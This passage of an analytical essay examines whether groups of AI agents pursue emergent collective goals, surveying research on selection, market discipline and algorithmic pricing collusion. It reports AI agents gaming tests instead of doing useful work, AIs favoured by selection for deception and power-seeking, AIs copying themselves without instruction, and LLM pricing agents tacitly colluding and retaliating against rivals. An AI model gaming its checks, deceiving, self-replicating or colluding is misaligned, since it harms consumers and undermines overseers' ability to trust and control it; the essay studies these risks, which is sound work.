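Watson and colleagues then let the agents slowly adjust their links in whichever direction raised their own payoff at that moment. Suppose a lending AI and an advertising AI are both expanding. Each gains immediately if the link between them becomes more positive. If one were expanding and the other shrinking, each would gain if the link became more negative. Over time, the links therefore reflect which behaviours have occurred together. This is Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in the brain in which connections between cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

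The researchers repeatedly scrambled the agents' behaviour and let them settle again. Better arrangements tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the agents settled into them more often. The links therefore recorded these arrangements more strongly, which made them easier to reach. Before the links changed, the agents reached one of the two best arrangements in 0.08% of attempts. After 150 rounds of adjustment, they did so in 95.8%.

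The adjustable links did more than store earlier successes. They combined good parts of several mediocre arrangements, so the network first found a best arrangement after about 76 attempts on average, compared with about 1,010 when the links were fixed. Watson and colleagues always calculated the total payoff from the original links, so the agents hadn't simply made success easier to achieve. Results also improved in a test with 120 agents and randomly chosen links. A later paper, *Natural Induction* (2022), describes simulated springs, social networks and ecological communities that use associative learning of this kind to solve logic problems and Sudoku puzzles.

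This is the most striking example here of a group that pursues something its members don't. The agents had no information about the total and weren't trying to raise it, but the network was scrambled hundreds of times, recovered, and became steadily better at raising the total. The improvement depends on the scrambling, because without it the agents would reinforce whichever arrangement they reached first, good or bad. Behaviour must also change much faster than links, and the links in the experiments were symmetric, so the agents were playing a potential game. Watson and colleagues conjecture that a weaker version of the effect would survive without symmetry.

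The heater network meets some of these conditions. Companies change prices every day but change their banks and suppliers slowly, and they have an obvious reason to strengthen the relationships that are profitable now. Interest rate changes and supply problems occasionally disturb them, though much less thoroughly than a complete scrambling would. Symmetry is harder to find, because a trading AI that bets against a heater maker gains from that company's losses.

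Even if the network did learn this way, it would raise the total of its members' scores, which could conflict with throughput, as the local makers' profits did when the government kept imports out.

### When rival AIs serve the user

Competition may also lead AIs to serve someone whose interests none of them shares. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI has the goal of good treatment for the patient, but also the goal of getting its sponsor's drug prescribed.

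The biases can cancel out, provided some weighted average of the AIs' aims, with no negative weights, matches the doctor's aim apart from a constant. If every drug has its own AI, a simple average works, because exactly one sponsor gets its bonus whatever the doctor prescribes.

Suppose we measure everyone's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average differs from the doctor's aim by at most ε. Collina and colleagues proved that, in any Nash equilibrium between the AIs, the doctor does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI. This holds if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the doctor to the best treatment, or if the doctor tests all the AIs and then consults only the most useful one.

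To prove this, suppose the AIs had left the doctor badly informed. Any one of them could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned AI would give. In an equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so the weighted average of their scores can't rise either. That average closely follows the doctor's own success, so better advice couldn't have helped the doctor much.

The condition can fail when all the AIs share a bias. Suppose two heater makers each have an AI that advises a household, and each AI values its own company's heater 0.3 more than the household does. If the household is certain to buy one of the two heaters, the biases cancel. But the household might be better off buying neither, and both AIs favour a sale. The AIs' average then overvalues buying by 0.15, so ε is 0.075 and the household could lose up to 0.15. Adding a savings bank's AI that valued not buying 0.3 more than the household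 does would restore the balance. In the finance-persuasion network, nearly every AI profits from more spending, and competition between them wouldn't remove that bias.

The AIs must also take one another into account. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a court where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer acts as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor gains nothing by revealing evidence, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough for the judge to acquit all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. The judge therefore gets a third of all cases wrong, even though the two lawyers' aims add up exactly to the judge's.

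Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of flawed AIs can match a person better than any one of them does. They used 100 differently worded prompts to make versions of a language model, each of which predicted how much people would like various films. The best weighted mixture had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than that version, so the improvement depended on the weights. This supports the condition, but it doesn't show that real AI companies would compete as the theorem requires, with each company choosing its AI's behaviour once and the user drawing perfect conclusions from what the AIs say. One reason to doubt that rival AIs will always compete is that pricing AIs have kept prices high in experiments.

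### Prices that restrain AIs

In the doctor's case, the protection comes from competition over advice. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) studies whether ordinary prices can also protect people. In this model, every company gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent pursues both the company's profit and a score from a task that nobody authorised. For example, an agent that should be writing software may spend some of its capacity on passing tests without making the software work.

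If many agents do this, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. This is a control loop of the kind Critch recommends looking for, and it doesn't belong to any one company. But Pinter also assumes that diverted capacity makes a common loss more likely, such as a failure that spreads from one company to others. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores, so an agent has less to gain from useful work the more diversion it expects from the others.

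In one numerical example, these two effects produce three equilibria, in which the agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. If the agents always expected the latest level of diversion to continue, small disturbances would fade near 3% and 87% but grow near 35%. An investigator who disturbed the economy slightly at the low level would see it recover, and might conclude that its goal was useful production. The same experiment at the high level would suggest that its goal was to game tests, even though the agents have the same aims in both cases. So even if we know every member's aims, we may not be able to predict which goal the group will appear to have, because that can also depend on what the members expect of one another.

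Pinter also found that companies can install too much AI. In one example, they choose a capacity of 1 because each owner ignores how its own investment affects wages and the common risk, but people would be best off with about 0.86. This is a little like the excessive growth in Critch's stories, but here the extra capacity is partly wasted, and more diversion at a given capacity lowers output. The result can reverse with two industries. If companies that make electronic devices install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software AIs back to useful work and leave people better off.

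The size of these effects in practice is unclear. Pinter prompted four language models for plausible values, and their twelve central estimates all implied a single equilibrium with between 1% and 7% of capacity diverted. These values are guesses rather than measurements, and two of the scenarios the models supplied implied a common loss, with probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

The finance-persuasion network fits part of this model. An advertising AI that collects clicks from people who will never buy a heater diverts its owner's budget, and the lost sales give the owner a reason to object. But the model leaves out persuasion, because its AIs can't change what people want or how governments regulate them. It also keeps the AIs' aims fixed, whereas real companies can replace their AIs with copies of whichever ones earn the most.

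## Selection for growth, and why the goal might be throughput

When companies replace their AIs with copies of the best earners, the mix of AIs changes even if no single AI learns anything. This is selection, a change in a population because some members grow, are copied or attract money faster than others. Selection may be the best reason to expect a network to pursue throughput rather than some other goal. A potential function can be almost any quantity, depending on the payoffs, but selection favours whatever grows, and a growing firm usually has more money passing through it.

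### Faster growers take over

The standard model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own growth rate minus the population's average. Suppose firms that grow 10% a year have half of all turnover and firms that grow 5% have the other half. The average is 7.5%, so the faster firms' share grows by about 2.5% in the first year, from 50% to a little over 51%.

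The average growth rate also rises, at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates, which measures how widely they differ. Multiplying each type's change in share by its growth rate and adding up the results gives the average of the squared growth rates minus the square of the average, which is the variance. A population's growth therefore speeds up unless all its members grow equally fast. The biologist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is an attempt to adapt such mathematics to AIs that help design their successors.

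Suppose that firms differ only in how much of their turnover they spend on persuasion, and that every dollar spent brings back $1.50. A firm that spends 10% of its turnover on persuasion grows 5% a round, and one that spends 20% grows 10%. If the two kinds of firm start with equal shares of total turnover, those spending 20% hold about 72% of it after 20 rounds. Average growth rises from 7.5% to about 8.6% a round, although no firm has changed its behaviour or tried to raise the average.

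A process like this could also restore growth after interference. If the government capped persuasion at 10% of turnover, all the firms would grow 5% a round, so selection wouldn't favor any of them. But if one firm found a method the cap didn't cover, such as unpaid endorsements, it would outgrow the rest and average growth would start to rise again. How well the market recovered would depend on how often firms tried something new.

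### When every firm gains but the total doesn't

The illustration assumes that the extra 50 cents is new spending. If persuasion only moves customers from one firm to another, the heavy persuaders still gain market share, because shares depend only on how fast firms grow relative to each other. Their share could rise from 50% to 72% in 20 rounds while total turnover stayed at $100 million. Selection among firms therefore need not maximise total turnover, even though each firm would gain by persuading more.

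Spending on persuasion would rise from $15 million to about $17 million. If we also counted the sales of the advertising companies that receive this money, throughput would rise by about $2 million. In the first case, by contrast, the firms' total turnover more than quadruples. The evidence from Molinari and Turino and from Wang and Gambaro is mixed, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to reality.

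People also have limited attention, so the return on persuasion probably falls as firms do more of it. The next table changes the illustration so that the return depends on how much firms spend on average.

| Average spending on persuasion, as a share of turnover | Return on each dollar | Growth of a firm that spends 10% | Growth of a firm that spends 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.75 | 7.5% | 15% |
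| 15% | $1.50 | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | $1.25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 25% | $1.00 | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the firm that spends 20% grows twice as fast as the firm that spends 10%, so heavy persuaders take over. But all firms grow 7.5% a round if they all spend 10%, and only 5% if they all spend 20%, so selection has slowed the whole market's growth. If some firms spent still more, the slowdown would continue until average spending reached 25% and growth stopped. Fisher's result doesn't apply here, because it requires each type's growth rate to stay the same as the mix changes.

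The rise in Meta's ad prices could mean that attention is getting scarcer, or that the ads work better than before.

### What markets reward

Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can make many of the same predictions without this assumption, because unprofitable firms disappear whatever their managers were thinking. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveller has changed route.

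The survivors have to make a profit, but they needn't be very good, because they can profit by being better than their actual rivals. They may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A heater maker that has lasted a century may likewise owe its survival to chance rather than to any goal.

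Firms pass Alchian's test by making a profit, which can conflict with throughput. The heater firm that earned more by switching to fewer, more durable heaters would pass more easily. But survival also depends on what firms do with their profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that keep more in reserve are worse for their owners but more likely to survive, so selection may favour firms that accumulate money over firms that pay it out.

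Similarly, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that wealth goes to the investor whose share of it has the highest expected growth rate. An investor can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings according to the true probabilities of future events.

For example, suppose 60% of winters are cold. Each year, two investors divide their savings between one asset that pays only after a cold winter and another that pays only after a mild one. The careful investor puts 60% into the first asset and 40% into the second, and the overconfident investor puts in 90% and 10%. Each cold winter cuts the ratio of the careful investor's wealth to the other's by a third, and each mild winter quadruples it. If they start equal and save the same fraction, then after six cold winters and four mild ones the careful investor is about 22 times as rich. But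 if the careful investor spends 40% of their wealth every year and the overconfident one spends 5%, the overconfident investor is more than four times as rich after the same ten winters.

So a market can reward saving more than accurate forecasting. An AI fund that reinvests everything has an advantage over a family that sells some of its shares to pay for a holiday, even if the family makes better forecasts. The result suggests that money will shift towards whoever consumes the least of it, but it doesn't establish that the economy as a whole will grow, because it concerns shares of wealth rather than the total.

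Good forecasters don't always survive, even if they are patient by nature. When investors can't insure against every event, very optimistic ones may push asset prices up. Rational investors may then spend more now and save less, and so lose their share of the market. In the finance-persuasion network, a content AI could have this effect by making investors too hopeful about heater makers.

Selection among firms can also fail to reach a stable outcome. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. As one type of firm expands, it changes the prices everyone faces, and therefore which type is most profitable. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had warned in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximisation because of selection, they should model the selection itself. Likewise, anyone who believes that selection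 makes a network maximise throughput should model that selection.

### Energy flow

Biologists have an older argument that selection increases throughput directly. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that organisms that capture more energy and turn it into growth and offspring tend to spread. As long as some available energy is unused, selection should therefore increase the total flow of energy through living things.

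The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the maximum power principle, according to which the systems that obtain useful energy at the highest rate win out, even if they waste a lot of energy. *Time's Speed Regulator* (1955), which Odum wrote with the physicist Richard Pinkerton, explains why speed and efficiency conflict. For example, a 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm supplies 36 watts to a device with the same resistance, but wastes half its energy. If the device's resistance is 3 ohms, the battery wastes only a quarter of its energy but supplies just 27 watts.

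Lotka's principle applies only when there is spare energy. A tree that grows faster in an open field adds to the total light that plants capture, but a taller tree in a dense forest mostly takes light from its neighbours, much as a persuasive firm may take its rivals' customers. Companies, unlike trees, also pay for their energy. A heater maker that halves its electricity bill can cut its prices and expand, so competition may reduce the energy used per heater while raising the number of heaters. The principle is therefore a useful analogy for an economy but not good evidence of how one behaves.

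### Does money force an economy to grow?

Some economists think that an economy with bank-created money has to grow, whether or not selection favours growth. In the simplest version of the argument, a bank creates $100 by lending it and the borrower owes $105 a year later, so the extra $5 can come only from somebody else's new loan. But if the bank spends the $5 on wages and dividends, borrowers can earn it back by selling things to the bank's staff and shareholders, and this can continue for ever without growth.

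Mathias Binswanger's version, in *Is There a Growth Imperative in Capitalist Economies?* (2009), is harder to answer. In it, banks keep part of their interest income to build up their own capital. If they keep $1 of the $5, firms as a group receive less than they pay out unless somebody borrows more. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor replied in *Does Credit Create a 'Growth Imperative'?* (2015) with a simulated economy in which debt carries interest and the economy can still stay the same size. Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit (2017) compared several such models and traced the pressure to grow to people and firms that keep accumulating wealth rather than to interest itself.

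That diagnosis seems right, and it connects this dispute to selection. If wealth drifts towards investors who spend the least, more of the economy's income goes to people and programs that don't return it to shops and workers. Somebody else then has to borrow or invest more, or total spending falls. A network of AI funds that reinvested everything could therefore make an economy of constant size harder to maintain. But a slump would also bring saving and borrowing back into balance, so this would be a pressure to grow or shrink rather than a goal of growth.

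Even if spending grew indefinitely, energy use might grow more slowly. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025*, the world economy grew by 3.2% in 2024 and energy demand by 2.2%, so the energy used per dollar of output fell by about 1%. This slower growth in energy use is called relative decoupling. In absolute decoupling, energy use falls while output rises. Some rich countries have managed this for years at a time, though partly by importing goods whose manufacture uses energy elsewhere.

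Helmut Haberl and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions, but lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Countries had reduced their use of primary energy, such as coal and oil, relative to output, largely by wasting less when converting it into heat, light and motion. The useful energy left after conversion had tracked output much more closely. So a network that raised turnover would probably raise energy use too, but proportionally less, and the relationship could change as technology improves.

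### Selection among AIs

So far in this argument, AIs have mattered only through the firms that own them. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will also act on AIs themselves, because AIs differ from one another, developers copy some features into later versions, and some AIs spread more than others. For example, one company might instruct its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival instructs its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. In Hendrycks's view, this process favours AIs that deceive people and seek power. Since people can copy and change software quickly, many generations of AIs could pass in the time it takes to write a regulation.

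Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that Hendrycks moves from a very broad definition of natural selection to conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Dog breeders select too, and have produced many obedient and gentle animals. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, AIs are more like dogs than wolves. Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators set strict standards. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision would be very dangerous.

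*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes the AIs submissive rather than domineering. It warns instead that AIs will flatter people and confirm their unrealistic beliefs.

Domestication is a good answer to the claim that AIs will evolve to be selfish, but a weaker one to the claim that they will evolve to raise throughput, because higher throughput may be close to what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich point out that some people breed dogs to fight. If competing heater makers each keep whichever advertising AI sells the most heaters, each company fully controls the breeding of its own AIs, but none is selecting for a sensible total number of heaters. Aviation also had the advantage that everyone can see a plane crash, while persuasion has no failures that visible.

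Biologists disagree about how soon AIs might escape human control over their copying. In April 2026, researchers from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two other institutions warned that AIs capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this is further off than they suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered similar criticism in *Reply to Boudry* by pointing to experiments in which AIs had already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They also argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex AI by its behaviour in tests and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

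### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models how selection can defeat buyers who can't see everything. Machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make consumer goods and new machines, and each machine copies its own software into the machines it makes. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and then only consumer goods, while a slightly greedy one makes more than one copy first. People can't edit the software, but they can pay less for machines they distrust and give them less electricity.

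If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, prices can keep the greedy machines from spreading. But Ely and Szentes proved that if buyers have only an imperfect signal of the software, however precise, the only stable outcome is that machines produce more machines and nothing else.

Suppose buyers measure how many copies each machine makes, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. An efficient machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine that does. They catch 12.5% of the machines that make 1.05 copies, so that line shrinks by about 8% a generation. But they catch only 0.5% of the machines that make 1.01 copies, so that line grows by about 0.5% a generation.

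The proof relies on errors becoming gradually rarer as they get larger. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and its line would shrink too. So the claim that even the slightest imperfection leads to disaster is too strong outside the model, although small deviations probably do have an advantage in many markets.

This outcome is close to selection for throughput. Suppose the electricity supply lets one million machines produce two million units a year, or three million machines produce three million. Suppose also that every machine wears out after a year. With one million machines, half the output replaces them and people get the other half. With three million, output is 50% higher, the most the electricity can sustain, but all of it goes into replacing machines and people get nothing.

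The heater network lacks an important part of this model, because a lending AI doesn't make more lending AIs. Its owner decides whether to copy it and can usually alter it. The model would fit better if AIs designed their own successors and those designs contained small biases that the AIs' owners couldn't detect.

### When selection favours helpful AIs

Selection can also favour AIs that help people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from the fact that copies of one AI share software and computers, and so may all fail at once. If people first repair the AIs that have helped them, being helpful is insurance against such failures. Suppose a selfish AI multiplies its copies by 1.2 in a normal year but keeps only 10% of them after a shared failure. A helpful AI multiplies its copies by only 1.15 in a normal year, but after a failure people restore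 it to half its former number. After nine normal years and one failure, the selfish AI has about half as many copies as it started with, and the helpful one has nearly 1.8 times as many.

The advantage disappears if the selfish AI can also restore itself to half its former number, because it would then end with about 2.6 times as many copies as it started with. It also disappears if people can't tell the two AIs apart. Telling them apart takes effort, and everyone shares the benefits of helpful AIs, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. In the heater network, the companies would presumably do the restoring, starting with the AIs that earned them the most.

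### A market that selects its agents

Selection has changed groups of AI agents in an experiment. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token (roughly a short word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, which received a reworded copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

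The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they couldn't plan for the market. But in the market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10%. The surviving instructions in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

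Wrong answers spread, though nobody had asked for them, because agents that write less also calculate less carefully, and the market penalised only the writing. Every agent submitted an answer in every round, so the market that charged for tokens still produced 20 answers a round, but the number of correct ones fell from about seven to two. If we measured only the volume of answers, we would miss the decline.

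The experiment supports the claim that selection can give a group a direction that its members don't have. It doesn't show a group arriving at a goal that nobody set, because the researchers wrote the payment rules, one of which rewarded low token use. They also didn't change the rules partway through a run, which would have tested whether the population followed the new incentive. Selection was still incomplete after 25 rounds, since the average agent in the token market spent 160 units to earn 100.

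Pilgrim and colleagues kept the agents from communicating or trading with one another, to rule out strategy and collusion. Their market therefore had selection but lacked the links between lending, pricing and persuasion that make up the heater network.

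## Experiments with AI sellers and traders

Agents that can see each other's prices can base their own behaviour on what the others do, which Pilgrim and colleagues' agents could not do. In several experiments, researchers told each AI seller or trader to maximise only its own profit, then checked whether the group raised its combined profit instead.

Most of the pricing experiments use the same small market. Suppose two heater makers face a hundred shoppers a day, and each heater costs $100 to make. If the companies compete, each charges about $147 and earns about $2,230 a day, which is the Nash equilibrium for a single day. If one owner controlled both companies, it would charge about $192, and each company would earn $3,375 a day.

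When both makers charge $192, each has a reason to undercut the other. A maker that cuts its price to $173 earns about $4,040 that day, while its rival's profit falls to about $2,380 and their combined profit goes down. But if the rival then matches the cut, each earns only about $3,120 a day, and after three days the first maker has lost more than it gained. The threat of such a response could keep both prices high.

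Many economists call high prices collusion only when threats like this sustain them. The test for a collective goal is similar, since it also depends on how the group responds when someone disturbs it.

### Algorithms that learn to punish

The best-known early experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge in each situation. The situation here is the prices that both sellers charged recently. After each round, the program moves the score of the price it chose part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the profit it just earned plus a discounted value for future profits. If the old score is 100, the new estimate is 140 and the program moves a tenth of the way, the score becomes 104. The program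 usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random. Because the scores include future profits, a price cut can get a low score if the rival cuts its price in response.

The programs began with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate, but they settled on prices a little below the monopoly level and far above the competitive one. Researchers often measure the result with a profit index, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found an index of 0.86, which would give each heater maker about $3,215 a day.

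Calvano and colleagues then made one program cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually went back to their old prices. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, the rival cut its price by $1.30 for every dollar of the forced cut, and the program that had cut first lost money overall. A seller maximizing only that day's profit would have cut its price by 29 to 44 cents per dollar.

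This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a collective goal. Neither program's score included the other's profit, yet the pair restored the high prices after someone pushed them down. Collusion weakened with more sellers but was still substantial with three or four, and it persisted despite differences in costs and demand.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although they started raising prices much earlier. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 800 years to complete 300,000 rounds.

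### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its costs, its own sales and profits, up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

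The researchers tried two endings for these instructions, with 21 pairs of agents for each. The first was an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second was a suggestion to try risky or aggressive prices, with a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The average price with the second ending was about $169 on the heater scale, well above the competitive $147. It was higher still with the first, sometimes above $192, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first ending also knew that undercutting sells more, and said so in 20 out of 20 trials, so the second ending hadn't given agents any new information about demand.

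In another version, the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, this should weaken collusion, because a threat of future losses matters less to an impatient seller. But the average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affected prices by rewinding the simulations and replacing an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about $4 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. These effects were small compared with the gap of $20 or more between the agents' prices and the competitive price, but they might build up over many rounds.

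When an agent whose instructions had the first ending faced one whose instructions had the second, the second agent charged less and earned more. If owners copied the more profitable seller's instructions, the second ending would spread, lowering prices and the sellers' combined profit. Selection may therefore work against this kind of joint goal even when the goal emerges easily between identical agents.

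The tendency persisted in a newer model. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents given the first ending charged $179 on average, and their profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first ending, 76% of pairs charged more than the competitive price, though only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level.

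### Two reasons for traders to hold back

Traders who know that a share is worth more than its price face a similar temptation. Heavy buying raises the price and reduces everyone's profit, but each trader gains by buying a little more than the others. In a simple market with two such traders, each would earn an eighth more than in competition if both cut their orders by about a quarter.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let Q-learning programs trade in a market of this kind. The programs could see the resulting price but not one another's orders, and random trading by others also moved the price. They still earned more than they would have in competition, and did so in two different ways.

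One way depends on learned threats. If the price moves much further than cautious trading would explain, the programs start trading heavily, which reduces everyone's profits for a while. This occurred only when there was little random trading and many other investors traded without regard to the share's true value. With more random trading, a program can't distinguish a rival's cheating from a chance price movement.

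The other way depends on a shared error in learning. Suppose a cautious order always earns $100, while a heavy order earns either $320 or minus $80, with equal probability. The heavy order earns more on average, $120, but after a few unlucky results a program may score it below $100 and stop placing it. The program then gets no new results to correct the score. Good luck doesn't cause a lasting error, because the program keeps placing the order until the results average out. Over time, all the programs therefore become too cautious, which raises their profits.

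Reducing random trading strengthens the threats but weakens the learning error. Making the programs more patient also strengthens the threats but has little effect on the error. Losses from the threats fall mainly on investors who ignore the share's value, while losses from the error fall mainly on the random traders.

By this standard, only the threats could amount to a collective goal. The learning error is a by-product, because nothing would stop a program that overcame it from taking a larger share of the profit. Dou and colleagues reply that nobody would want to introduce a better program, since rivals would upgrade too and the extra profits would vanish. This isn't very convincing, because the same reasoning should stop two heater makers from starting an advertising war, yet each gains by advertising whether or not the other does. Upgrading would be unattractive only if rivals followed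 so quickly that the first trader to upgrade gained almost nothing.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable given the word's ordinary meaning. But a collective goal doesn't require any of those things, so changing the word wouldn't settle whether the traders have one.

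### Are the sellers just bad at competing?

Some critics think faulty learning explains the high prices in these experiments too. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss an early warning sign from a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak. The Q-learning firms in that study chose how much to produce, and produced less than competitive firms would. But firms with no memory and no concern for the future produced even less. Such firms can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so threats can't explain their low output.

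Later critics focused on how the programs explore. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggesting that sellers collude because they try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to explore moves prices towards the competitive level. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also traced high prices to the way algorithms learn. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs Asker's group studied explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Both sides may be right about the programs they studied.

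Calvano and colleagues also argued that companies would soon drop a program that was bad at making money, so regulators should worry only about well-optimised collusion. This assumes that owners can recognise a bad program. Alchian pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive. If every seller uses a program with the same flaw, none will look worse than the others, and all will make more money than they would in competition.

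Language models can also be poor competitors. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Markets of language-model agents came less close to the competitive outcome than markets of people did. A price that differs from the competitive one may therefore mean only that the agents trade badly.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) defends the collusive interpretation. In three runs with five GPT-4 firms, the four largest consistently produced less than competitive firms would, while the smallest produced more, and every firm earned at least its competitive profit. The paper argues that the agents could easily have reached the competitive outcome, so the large firms' lower output was intentional.

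*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a more striking case, from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. Two language-model firms could each sell the same two products, but each made a different one more cheaply, at a cost of 40 instead of 50. In all ten runs, each firm ended up with nearly the whole market for its cheaper product. Lower costs alone don't explain this, because if demand falls in a straight line from a top price of 100, a competitive firm with costs of 50 should still make about 36% of the sales. But neither this result nor the one with five firms shows what would have happened if one firm had broken the pattern.

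### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu test this by copying a running market, making one agent cut its price in the copy, and comparing the rival's next moves with its moves in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so differences in the rival's moves should come mainly from the cut.

The researchers used the test on small, 0.6-billion-parameter language models that they had trained to sell. Some had trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against one that often undercut them. The researchers then paired each model with a copy of itself, as might happen if two companies rented the same AI. The table shows one example of each type.

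| | Trained against a copying rival | Trained against an undercutting rival |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about twice the cost | about twice the cost |
| Profit, relative to competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a forced cut of $1 | none | cuts by $1 |
| Cutter's gain from a 10% cut, relative to one round's competitive profit | 39% | −18% |

An observer who saw only prices and profits couldn't tell these pairs apart. The first model had learned that cutting its price later hurt it, but it never learned to respond to a rival's cut because its training rival never cut first. The second had learned to match cuts because this won back sales in the next round. Its training didn't reward it for keeping combined profits high, but matching cuts kept them high when the model was paired with a copy of itself.

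The effect was fragile. Only four of the nine models that trained against the undercutting rival deterred price cuts of 10% when paired with copies of themselves, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No model learned on its own to start a price war that would have made the undercutting rival stop, because the models hardly ever tried one. When the researchers forced such wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but mostly only in situations they had practised.

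Larger models that had only received instructions rarely punished a rival for cutting its price. GPT-5.2 matched a forced 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models also wrote about them but didn't retaliate. Fish and colleagues had found that agents tended to charge less after a rival had charged less, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu weakened this evidence by finding a similar pattern in an agent instructed to consider only current profit.

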